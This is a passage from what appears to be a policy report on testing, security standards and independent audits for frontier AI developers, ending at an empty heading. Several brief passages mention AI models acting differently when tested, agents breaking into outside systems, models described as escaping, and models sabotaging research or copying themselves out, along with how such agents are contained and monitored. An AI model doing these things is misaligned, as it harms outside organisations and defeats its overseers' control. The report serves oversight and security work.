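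Impact assessments suit near-term risks such as discrimination in hiring, credit and housing. The organisation using the system can often carry them out better than its developer can. They are much less suited to catastrophic risks from a general-purpose model, because there is no large record of past catastrophes to check the model against.

### What follows from a test without failures

For severe risks, the result that everyone hopes for is a long series of tests in which nothing goes wrong. How reassuring it should be depends on the number of tests. Suppose that a model has the same unknown chance p of failing in each run, and that the runs are independent, so that the result of one does not affect another. The probability of seeing no failure in n runs is then

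(1 − p)^n.

If p is large, a clean record is unlikely. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, this value is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 100 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. To lower that limit to 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 runs without a failure. If each run takes an hour, that is 34 years of running time, although testers can run many copies at once. The true rate could be far lower than the limit, or even zero, but the tests alone don't justify claiming that it is.

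Suppose people use the model 10 million times a day. Passing 100 tests without a failure is compatible with up to 300,000 failures a day, and passing 300,000 tests is compatible with up to 100. Testers would need 30 million clean tests to show that the model fails less than once a day on average. A hundred rude answers a day would be a nuisance, but giving usable help with a weapon even once a month could be too often.

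These figures assume that test runs are independent, but in practice this assumption fails in several ways. One is that tests tend to cluster. If testers run a model 100 times in each of ten scenarios, and the scenario determines whether the model fails, their 1,000 runs amount to only ten observations. The upper limit on the share of scenarios in which the model fails is then about 26%, rather than the 0.3% given by the formula for independent runs.

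Malicious users look for the rare request that works, repeat it and tell others. A weakness that affects one request in a million can therefore account for most of what an attacker sends. Copies of a model also share their flaws, so an unusual situation that affects thousands of copies can make them fail together. A hospital network or a power company could cope far more easily with a thousand failures spread over three years than with a thousand in one afternoon, even if the average failure rate over the three years is the same. Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them.

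The calculation can also be too pessimistic. Red-teamers choose requests they expect to cause failures, so a model that fails in 3% of their tests may fail far less often with ordinary users, and other safeguards may catch some of those failures. Engineers in other industries do not rely on test counts alone. Aircraft makers, for example, also use what they know about how parts fail. AI developers lack comparable knowledge, so they rely more on tests, which are least informative about rare failures.

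### Testing by governments

A company that stands to profit from a release has a reason to interpret doubtful results generously. Government testers have less reason to do so, and they may have classified knowledge about weapons and attacks that the company lacks. In the United States, CAISI does most of this testing, under voluntary agreements with five developers. Edwards reports that its evaluators can examine models before and after release, including in classified settings, and bring in specialists from other agencies. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, but had no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

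CAISI is small for such a task. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). It lost two directors in 2026, one of them within days of his appointment, and the head of its parent institute was running it in November. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on AI systems no longer appeared.

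CAISI's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press attributes this claim to two unnamed former officials. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others expect closer contact to bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders could judge the effects more easily if CAISI still published its results.

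UK AISI has a similar role in Britain. It tests models that developers choose to share and has no power to stop a release. Its advantage is that it publishes some results in enough detail for others to examine, as it did for Mythos and for the simulated supply-chain attacks by Astra. Readers can see, for example, that the Mythos result rests on ten runs per checkpoint and judge how strong that evidence is. But the leading developers are American, and UK AISI needs their permission, and perhaps the US government's, to test a model early. American officials have written but not published rules for early access, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, says it is unclear whether those rules prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

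### The executive order of June 2026

Those rules stem from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the text in the Federal Register (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), the process has four steps:

- Security agencies build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.
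- A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, these steps cannot be read as a compulsory licence. The order is also narrow, and would not cover a model that could help to make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, although CAISI could examine such a model under its own agreements. The 30-day limit is long enough for a round of cyber tests but too short for a trial like the one with 153 novices. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government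 access to frontier models*.

Within weeks, people were disputing whether the scheme was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The measure, which CSIS describes as a ban on access by people who are not US citizens, made the models unavailable to the public. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

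*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that no developer could see such a request as optional after what had happened to Anthropic. The center is left-leaning and has campaigned against the administration on many issues, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. The legal position is less clear. Just Security points out that the president could not have created a compulsory scheme without an existing power or a new act of Congress, and the order names no such power. Export controls gave the administration another way to apply pressure.

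Nobody outside the process knows what GPT-5.6 had to pass. The administration completed its framework for the scheme in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October, according to Conner. The clearance therefore shows little more than that officials had no remaining objection. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass them. But the government could publish how many tests it ran, what types of risk it examined and how it decided, without revealing the tests.

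Another weakness is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises this objection and proposes that federally funded research centres, which already hold security clearances and take no money from developers, do the assessments, while agencies keep the final decision. This would take longer, but it could catch errors in the benchmark, which would affect every model the government tests with it.

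Some legislators want to make the tests compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to their most capable models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to check whether a model has serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model.

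### The comparison with drug approval

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea of government vetting to the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as K&L Gates reports in *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time* (2026). According to CSIS, he spoke of releasing models once they had been "proven safe". The FDA works roughly this way for new drugs. The manufacturer cannot sell a drug until it has shown, to the agency's satisfaction, that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use, so a drug stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive.

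Neither the executive order nor the Gottheimer bill puts the burden of proof on developers in this way. Under the order, a developer that declines to take part may still release its model, at least formally. Under the bill, it would have to wait for the NSA, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. If the NSA were overworked, models could therefore be released before it had finished assessing them, whereas a backlog at the FDA delays products. That would be a serious flaw if the testing body had a budget like CAISI's. The bill's supporters can reply that a deadline stops officials from blocking a model indefinitely for political reasons, which is a reasonable worry after the dispute over Anthropic.

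The FDA also has more ways to obtain evidence. According to the AI Now Institute, manufacturers design their own studies, but the FDA approves the designs and inspects trials and factories. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, so a bandage faces less scrutiny than a pacemaker. A similar system for AI could require a large uplift trial for a model approaching expert level in virology and only routine tests for a minor update.

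Safety is easier to assess for a drug than for a general-purpose model. A drug is a fixed substance given to certain patients for a certain condition, so regulators can weigh its benefits against its risks for those patients. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its developer may change it every few weeks. Requiring developers to prove a model safe for every use would amount to a ban. A more workable requirement would be to show that the risk of a few named harms, such as help with a biological weapon, is below a stated level. Even that would be hard to meet, because ruling out rare failures takes many tests.

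Drug regulators have the same problem. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a certain reaction, it could still affect 1 in 1,000 people, which would mean thousands harmed if millions take the drug. The FDA therefore continues to collect evidence after approval. Manufacturers must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, and the agency can demand further studies or order a recall. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a reporting system for harms from AI for similar reasons. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall the copies of a model whose weights have been published.

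### Is release the right moment?

Some critics accept all of this but object that an assessment shortly before release comes too late to prevent the model from being stolen or malfunctioning while the developer is still using it internally.

The objection is strong for theft and loss of control, but weaker for misuse, because criminals cannot use a model they have no access to. Release expands access from a few thousand employees, whom the company can vet and monitor, to millions of customers, most of whom it knows little about. A check before release is therefore worthwhile even if the model was also checked earlier.

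Developers can also add checks at earlier stages. In October 2026 three federal agencies, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. Under these practices, developers should assess the risks before they begin a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and start only when their leadership is satisfied, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The company therefore still judges its own work. Developers should also expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the computers they run on. This advice treats testing itself as a hazard, which makes sense when testers are trying to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities.

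An assessment done before training has to predict the model's abilities from those of its predecessors, because there is no model to test yet. Once training has begun, testers can examine checkpoints, but each result applies only to the version they tested. A developer could repeat the tests at fixed intervals and before it gives a model new tools or wider access to the company's network. That would take staff time and computing power when the company most wants to move fast.

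A model can also become more dangerous after release, because developers update it and customers connect it to new tools. CAISI's agreements allow for later tests, and the Gottheimer bill would require a new review after a substantial modification. In the months before release, governments still depend mostly on what developers volunteer. The executive order lets a company approach the government about an unfinished model, but the 30-day access period ends when the model is released to outside partners.

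## What do security standards for AI developers require?

Security standards mainly aim to stop people from stealing a model's weights from the developer's computers before its release. Developers also have to protect their customers' data and keep their own AI agents from attacking other people's computers.

### What needs protection

Theft of a model's weights is harder to contain than misuse of a model the developer still controls. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The models they could reach included Mythos Preview, running without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon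 filters off*, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it because the model had never left its control. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access, monitored their use or recovered the model.

A stolen model is cheap to use because the thief pays only to run it, not to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes).

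Customers' data needs different protection from model weights. A developer can keep spare copies of the weights offline, but it has to process conversations and uploaded files on machines that customers can reach over the internet. Leaked conversations expose customers and can also help a competitor copy some of the model's abilities, even if the weights are perfectly secure. The competitor does this through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign actors have bought logs of conversations from legitimate accounts for this purpose.

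To protect outsiders from its AI agents, a developer has to control what leaves its network as well as what enters. Agents inside the company may have passwords, tools and the skill to write attacks, and several broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that researchers often work with versions that lack the public version's guardrails. A malicious employee could therefore also use one of these versions to attack outsiders.

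Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, treat a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. They expect most defences against hostile states to help against such a model too, although their first draft contains no measures specific to it. But a defence against theft may not contain a model. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a cap on outgoing data can make stealing them very slow, while a model attacking another company may need to send only a few kilobytes, which almost any cap would allow. To contain an agent, a developer also has to block all unapproved connections, give the agent few permissions and have someone ready to stop it.

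The isolation also has to be set up correctly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed three break-ins by its models to an outside firm's misconfigured test environment, which had left the models connected to the internet.

### The five RAND levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. With their help, it listed 38 ways to steal weights, from tricking employees into revealing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated how likely attackers of five strengths were to succeed at each. It then defined five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attacker each should withstand. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

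| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, careful management of encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few copies of the weights, approval by more than one person for sensitive access, an insider-threat programme |
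| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights even while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for top-secret information |

The attackers differ greatly in resources. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues imagine a state operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024, RAND believed that no company could yet reach SL5, and that one would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

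RAND estimated that an amateur would have a less than 20% chance of exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have a more than 80% chance. These estimates assume that the company has only basic security, and a successful exploit may be just one step towards obtaining the model's weights. A developer that attracts many weak attackers still can't ignore them, because the estimates apply to a single operation. If ten groups each had an independent 20% chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

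The limit on outgoing data shows why the higher levels are controversial. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets only ten gigabytes leave the storage system each day, a thief would need 200 days to take them all, and the developer would have a good chance of noticing. But a popular chatbot might produce a trillion tokens a day, or roughly four terabytes of text. If all that text left through one exit, a limit high enough to allow it would also let a thief take the weights in half a day. The developer could divide the service among many sites and limit each one, though this would make the service less efficient. Some of RAND's experts thought limiting outgoing data was extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

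The experts largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2. On defending against states, their opinions ranged from the view that SL3's controls would stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder the best attackers. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others considered such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical. The controls for the higher levels therefore reflect informed but untested opinion about what might work.

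Since 2024, researchers have specified parts of the scheme in more detail. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls, which RAND expects companies can phase in within six to twelve months. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from a task force that aims to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force began with measures that take years, such as constructing secure buildings and getting chipmakers to add protections.

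RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the knowledge of how to build better models. This knowledge is harder to protect than weights, because an employee can give away a valuable idea in a short conversation, which limits on outgoing data would not prevent.

### What laws and guidelines require

RAND never intended its levels as legal requirements. The EU's Code of Practice adopts the idea of choosing which attacker to defend against, but leaves the choice largely to the developer. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, explains that the developer states a "Security Goal" and that the protections it needs depend on that goal. These protections must guard against unauthorised network access and insider threats, and protect the weights of unreleased models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the measures also include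 background checks, independent security reviews and sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere.

Under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. This should stop a company from falling far behind its competitors, but it would help less if every company were equally vulnerable to the same hostile government.

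METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for companies that follow the code. It exempts a model from the security measures if the model is less capable than an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense, since nobody gains much by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But "less capable" needs a definition, because an open-weight model could be better at most tasks and still know less about dangerous viruses. An earlier METR sample set a firmer minimum of SL3.

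American state law is vaguer. California's S.B. 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company secures unreleased weights against changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. It sets no minimum level of security and doesn't specify which attackers developers must guard against, whereas the vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required protection against sophisticated ones. S.B. 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. By then, the state would have lost its best chance to warn possible victims. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers to report any theft of weights.

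NIST could supply some of the missing detail. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a general catalogue of security controls that American agencies have used for years. According to its project page, NIST is now writing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to particular uses of AI and to components such as training data and model weights. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and, in January 2026, an outline for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, such as software that forecasts which borrowers will repay. These systems matter to many more organisations than frontier models do, but foreign intelligence services have much less reason to steal their weights.

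RAND's 262 controls and the SL5 draft also build on 800-53, so a company that already uses that catalogue can see what it would have to add, and inspectors would not have to learn an entirely new system. The overlays are guidelines, however, so private developers do not have to follow them.

### What developers claim and what outsiders can check

Anthropic describes its security as ASL-3, a level on its own scale of AI Safety Levels that is not equivalent to RAND's similarly named SL3. Anthropic intends ASL-3 to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use previously unknown flaws, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's own account by the security blog rud.is. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

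In the same account, Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor any other frontier developer could withstand the attackers it excludes. It listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to the weights and hardware security keys. It attached caveats to six of the ten but removed them from the public version without indicating which six, so readers can't tell which controls have known gaps. Publishing the gaps could help attackers, so Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, but a company with poor security could give the same reason.

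Other evidence is broadly consistent with Anthropic's admission. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, but stressed that no public source confirmed this. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

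Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that neither was "even fully" at SL3. These sources may partly rely on one another, and none has published a list of controls that outsiders could check. They suggest that a capable state could probably steal a frontier model, but they can't support a finer ranking of the companies.

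Europe's rules will not make much more public, because companies that follow the code need to publish only high-level summaries of their frameworks, and only where necessary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That is a defensible compromise for security if someone with no stake in the company sees the full version. A test would be more informative than any document. RAND's SL3 already calls for an elite outside team, with access to the system's design, to try to break in. The company could publish who ran the test, what level of attacker they imitated and whether they reached the weights, while keeping the method secret.

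An accurate rating can go out of date as attackers improve, even if nothing changes at the company. AI models that can find unknown software flaws may give a criminal group abilities that only states had in 2024, so SL3 would have to stop stronger attacks. Many of RAND's controls also depend on encryption. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency said that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other agencies did not consider the danger immediate or widespread. RAND has revised the controls for SL3 once in two years. If attackers improve faster than RAND updates the controls, an SL3 rating will overstate a company's security.

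### The cost of tighter security

The basic controls cost little compared with training a frontier model, and many companies in other industries already have them. Security at SL4 and above changes how researchers work. Rosen said that isolating systems from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and limiting employees' access could slow model development.

In the SL5 design by Thiergart and colleagues, model weights stay in "enclaves", each inside a single building, where only tested and signed code may run. Researchers who need to move more data out of an enclave than the limit allows have to carry it on encrypted disks. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several distant data centres, which have to exchange data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the centres could synchronise once a day by physical delivery, but acknowledge that this kind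 of training may prove infeasible under their rules. If only one company adopted these rules, it could fall behind its rivals, which is a reason to plan early and to apply the strictest rules only to the most dangerous models, as the draft does.

Outside researchers could lose access too. Some academics need the weights to study why a model gives a certain answer. At SL5 they would have to work inside the enclave after extensive vetting, which a graduate student or a foreign researcher might not pass. Auditors would also need access, perhaps under supervision on the company's premises. Keeping all of them out would reduce the risk of theft, but it would leave the developer as the only one evaluating its model. Better software interfaces could ease this conflict by letting researchers run approved experiments on the weights without being able to copy them, so the developer would need to trust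 them much less.

### The conflict with open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, and RAND notes that securing particular copies then has no value. A strict duty to protect the weights of every frontier model would effectively ban open release. California's duty covers only unreleased weights, so developers remain free to publish.

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, let more people find and repair flaws, and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers. Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents had recently supported the last argument. The safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the company's work as an attack and blocked it, so it used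 open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Critics reply that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless". Defenders may also benefit less in biology than in computing, because a software company can send out a repair within days, but nobody can give people immunity to a new virus that quickly. Vetted access to a closed model with fewer restrictions would also have met Hugging Face's need without giving everyone the model.

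The better arguments for and against publishing model weights apply to different models. Publishing has real benefits when a model adds little to what criminals can already do, and a ban would achieve almost nothing. But if a model could give a novice expert help with a biological weapon, publishing its weights gives them to everyone who would otherwise have to steal them. The developer should have to assess that ability before release, because it can't recall the weights afterwards.

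Open models also limit what security can achieve. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best American models overall but beats some of them on certain tasks. If open models stay a year behind the frontier, protecting a closed model's weights keeps its abilities from criminals for only about a year, during which companies can repair software and governments can prepare.

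### Why opponents of regulation support security

People who reject most AI rules often make an exception for security, because they can worry about a foreign government stealing a model without believing that AI could escape human control. Protecting model weights also doesn't require judging which answers are biased or which uses are acceptable, and the company remains free to build and sell its model. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach the study's highest security level, and it appears in a collection of ideas for accelerating AI. Security appeals to people who want the United States to stay ahead of China, because they think a stolen model would lose that lead, and to people who fear a catastrophe, because theft would put a dangerous model in unknown hands.

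Developers have a commercial reason to protect their models' weights, which are among their most valuable property. But a developer whose weights are stolen loses sales, while other people bear most of the harm if the thief uses them in an attack. Developers left to themselves will therefore tend to spend less on security than the public interest requires. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The nuclear, chemical and health-care industries already face such requirements, and RAND has studied their enforcement of security standards as a model for AI.

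Not everyone who supports stronger security proposes to require it by law. Anthropic's model law, for example, left security measures out. Government help is easier to agree on. Rosen wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, which would strengthen their defences without creating any new power to punish them. Agreement on security is likely to weaken at SL4 and SL5, where the measures start to slow research that many supporters of security want to speed up.

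## What does an independent audit of an AI developer examine?

Outsiders cannot check how secure Anthropic is, because the company left important caveats out of its public list of security controls. An independent auditor could read the caveats, test the controls and publish a conclusion without revealing the gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such audits. Under its definition of a frontier AI audit, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. Some of the paper's 48 authors have a professional interest in more auditing, because they work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies.

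### How an audit differs from other checks

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop its model from helping with cyberattacks. Evaluators and red teams need only access to the model to test this, and they can report a score or a list of successful attacks without a standard for what is good enough. A certifier would need internal documents, but not necessarily access to the model, to check the company's management system against a published standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

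An independent auditor checks whether an AI developer's claims are true and whether the company's conduct matches its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The auditor needs access to the model and to internal records, such as incident reports and the minutes of release decisions. Auditors may also run evaluations and red-team the safeguards, so a report's title is a poor guide to the work it describes. Readers need to know what the assessors examined and what they compared it with.

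### Four kinds of risk

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud and sexual images of people who did not consent;
- unintended behaviour, from an agent that permanently deletes important files to a system that escapes human control;
- failures of information security, such as theft of model weights or customer data;
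- harm that arises from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence or help with self-harm.

The list includes both near-term and catastrophic risks. To check it, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms. The four categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the categories are broad and the database contains only past harms, but it does show that the list covers real harms as well as hypothetical ones.

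The scope is wider than that of American state law. According to the same paper, neither California's S.B. 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers the fourth category, so an auditor who checked only compliance with those acts could ignore a chatbot that encourages emotional dependence. The paper leaves out slow social changes, such as the loss of skills, because it focuses on harm that outsiders can link directly to a company's conduct. It also leaves out companies that only use other developers' models, so an employer whose hiring software discriminates would need a separate audit.

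### Why audit the whole company?

An auditor can assess a model accurately and still mislead people about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor can make the mistake of examining only the best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. In the security breach at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors, contractors reached a version of Mythos Preview that ran without its biological filters. An auditor who had tested only the filtered version would have missed that route. It is also a mistake to rely on audit results after the company has changed the system, perhaps by connecting a new tool or loosening a filter. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe whole, for example when a model that refuses a harmful request in one chat carries it out as a series of smaller steps inside an agent. Finally, a company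 may protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly.

To avoid these errors, auditors would examine three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Records of computing use matter because a large unexplained amount could mean the company has trained a model it did not disclose. Interviews can reveal that staff routinely skip a step the written policy requires.

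Auditing a whole company costs more than testing one model, and the results are harder to compare. But the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports auditing the whole company, because no test of a released model would have revealed the gap in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in how much the auditor can verify, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident readers can be in the auditor's conclusion rather than how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

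| Level | What auditors see | What they take on trust | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safeguards they can switch off; a few internal documents; some key staff | The company's written statements, including those about how it trained the model | A few weeks of tests revealed no glaring problem with this system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | The company tested the system as it said and followed its release procedure |
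| AAL-3, high | All models, including their weights; training data; internal messages about safety; major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has done no secret training above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records from all the hardware; buildings, at short notice | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat or broken well-studied encryption | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it would cheat given the chance |

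AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ mainly in the evidence auditors rely on. At AAL-1, auditors largely believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they use the company's documents as a guide but base their conclusions mostly on their own checks, including whether the model they tested is the one customers use. An audit at either level is unlikely to expose deliberate fraud. Financial audits have a similar limit, which auditors have long had trouble explaining to the public, which tends to believe that an audit guarantees honest accounts.

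Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. Training a frontier model costs far more, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a leading company. Access and qualified staff are harder to obtain than funding.

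### Why the upper levels are out of reach

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The hardest problem is that auditors at these levels have to know the company has left out nothing important, even though an employee could carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick or switch off a safeguard in seconds.

Records of computing use would help an auditor detect a secret model only if they were nearly perfect. Suppose a company performs 5 × 10^27 operations in a year and can account for 98% of them. The missing 2% comes to 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold for a frontier model. An auditor could not tell from these records whether the gap came from poor bookkeeping or a secret model.

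Auditors would also have to update their conclusions as the company changes its systems, and experts have not agreed on how large a change should invalidate an earlier result. The third problem is security, because anyone with access to model weights and training data is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its computers, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Secure computing environments could let auditors run tests without being able to copy anything, but when Anthropic and UK AISI tried one such system, they used only small models that were not in commercial service.

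AAL-4 also needs hardware that can prove what it has computed, because the auditor assumes the company may be cheating. The paper compares this level to verifying arms control treaties and suggests it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. It gives a rough guess that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon after the paper was published.

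### A worked example

In the earlier example, the developer claims to block help with cyberattacks. The auditor first has to make this claim precise by asking which models and customers it covers and what counts as help. The developer might reply that the public version of its newest model blocks at least 95% of requests for working attacks.

At AAL-1, the auditor asks for access to the model with and without its safeguards, its chain of thought, an overview of the filters, and a written statement that the public gets the same version. The auditor then sends 500 requests that the developer has never seen and so cannot have trained the model to refuse. With the safeguards off, the model provides a working attack for 400 of them. Without this step, a refusal might only mean that the model lacked the skill. With the safeguards on, 12 of those 400 requests still succeed.

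The auditor can report that the safeguards blocked 97% of the requests that the model could otherwise have fulfilled during three weeks of testing, which is consistent with the claim. But the auditor must rely on the company's statement that customers get the same safeguards.

At AAL-2, the auditor also asks for:

- a list of every version of the model and who can use it;
- the history of changes to the filters;
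- the company's own test results and enough detail to repeat some of them;
- a sample of the conversations the filters flagged, with a record of what staff did about each;
- the documents behind the release decision, and interviews with the people who made it and those who run the filters.

Suppose the auditor confirms that the tested version is the one on sale, but learns from the change history that engineers loosened a filter in March after complaints about false alarms, and that nobody repeated the tests until May. The auditor also finds from the list of versions that 30 business customers use the model with the filter off, and that the company has no record of vetting four of them.

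The auditor can now conclude that the claim is true of the current public version, that nobody knows whether it was true in April, and that the company broke its own vetting rule. An AAL-1 audit would have revealed none of this. The auditor still has to trust that the list of versions is complete, and so could miss a researcher's private copy without filters.

The company may well fix these problems before the report appears. That makes customers safer, but readers also need to know that the problems existed, because a company that often breaks its own rules will probably do so again. In September 2026 OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is reasonable as long as the final report describes what the assessors originally found.

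### What assessors have seen so far

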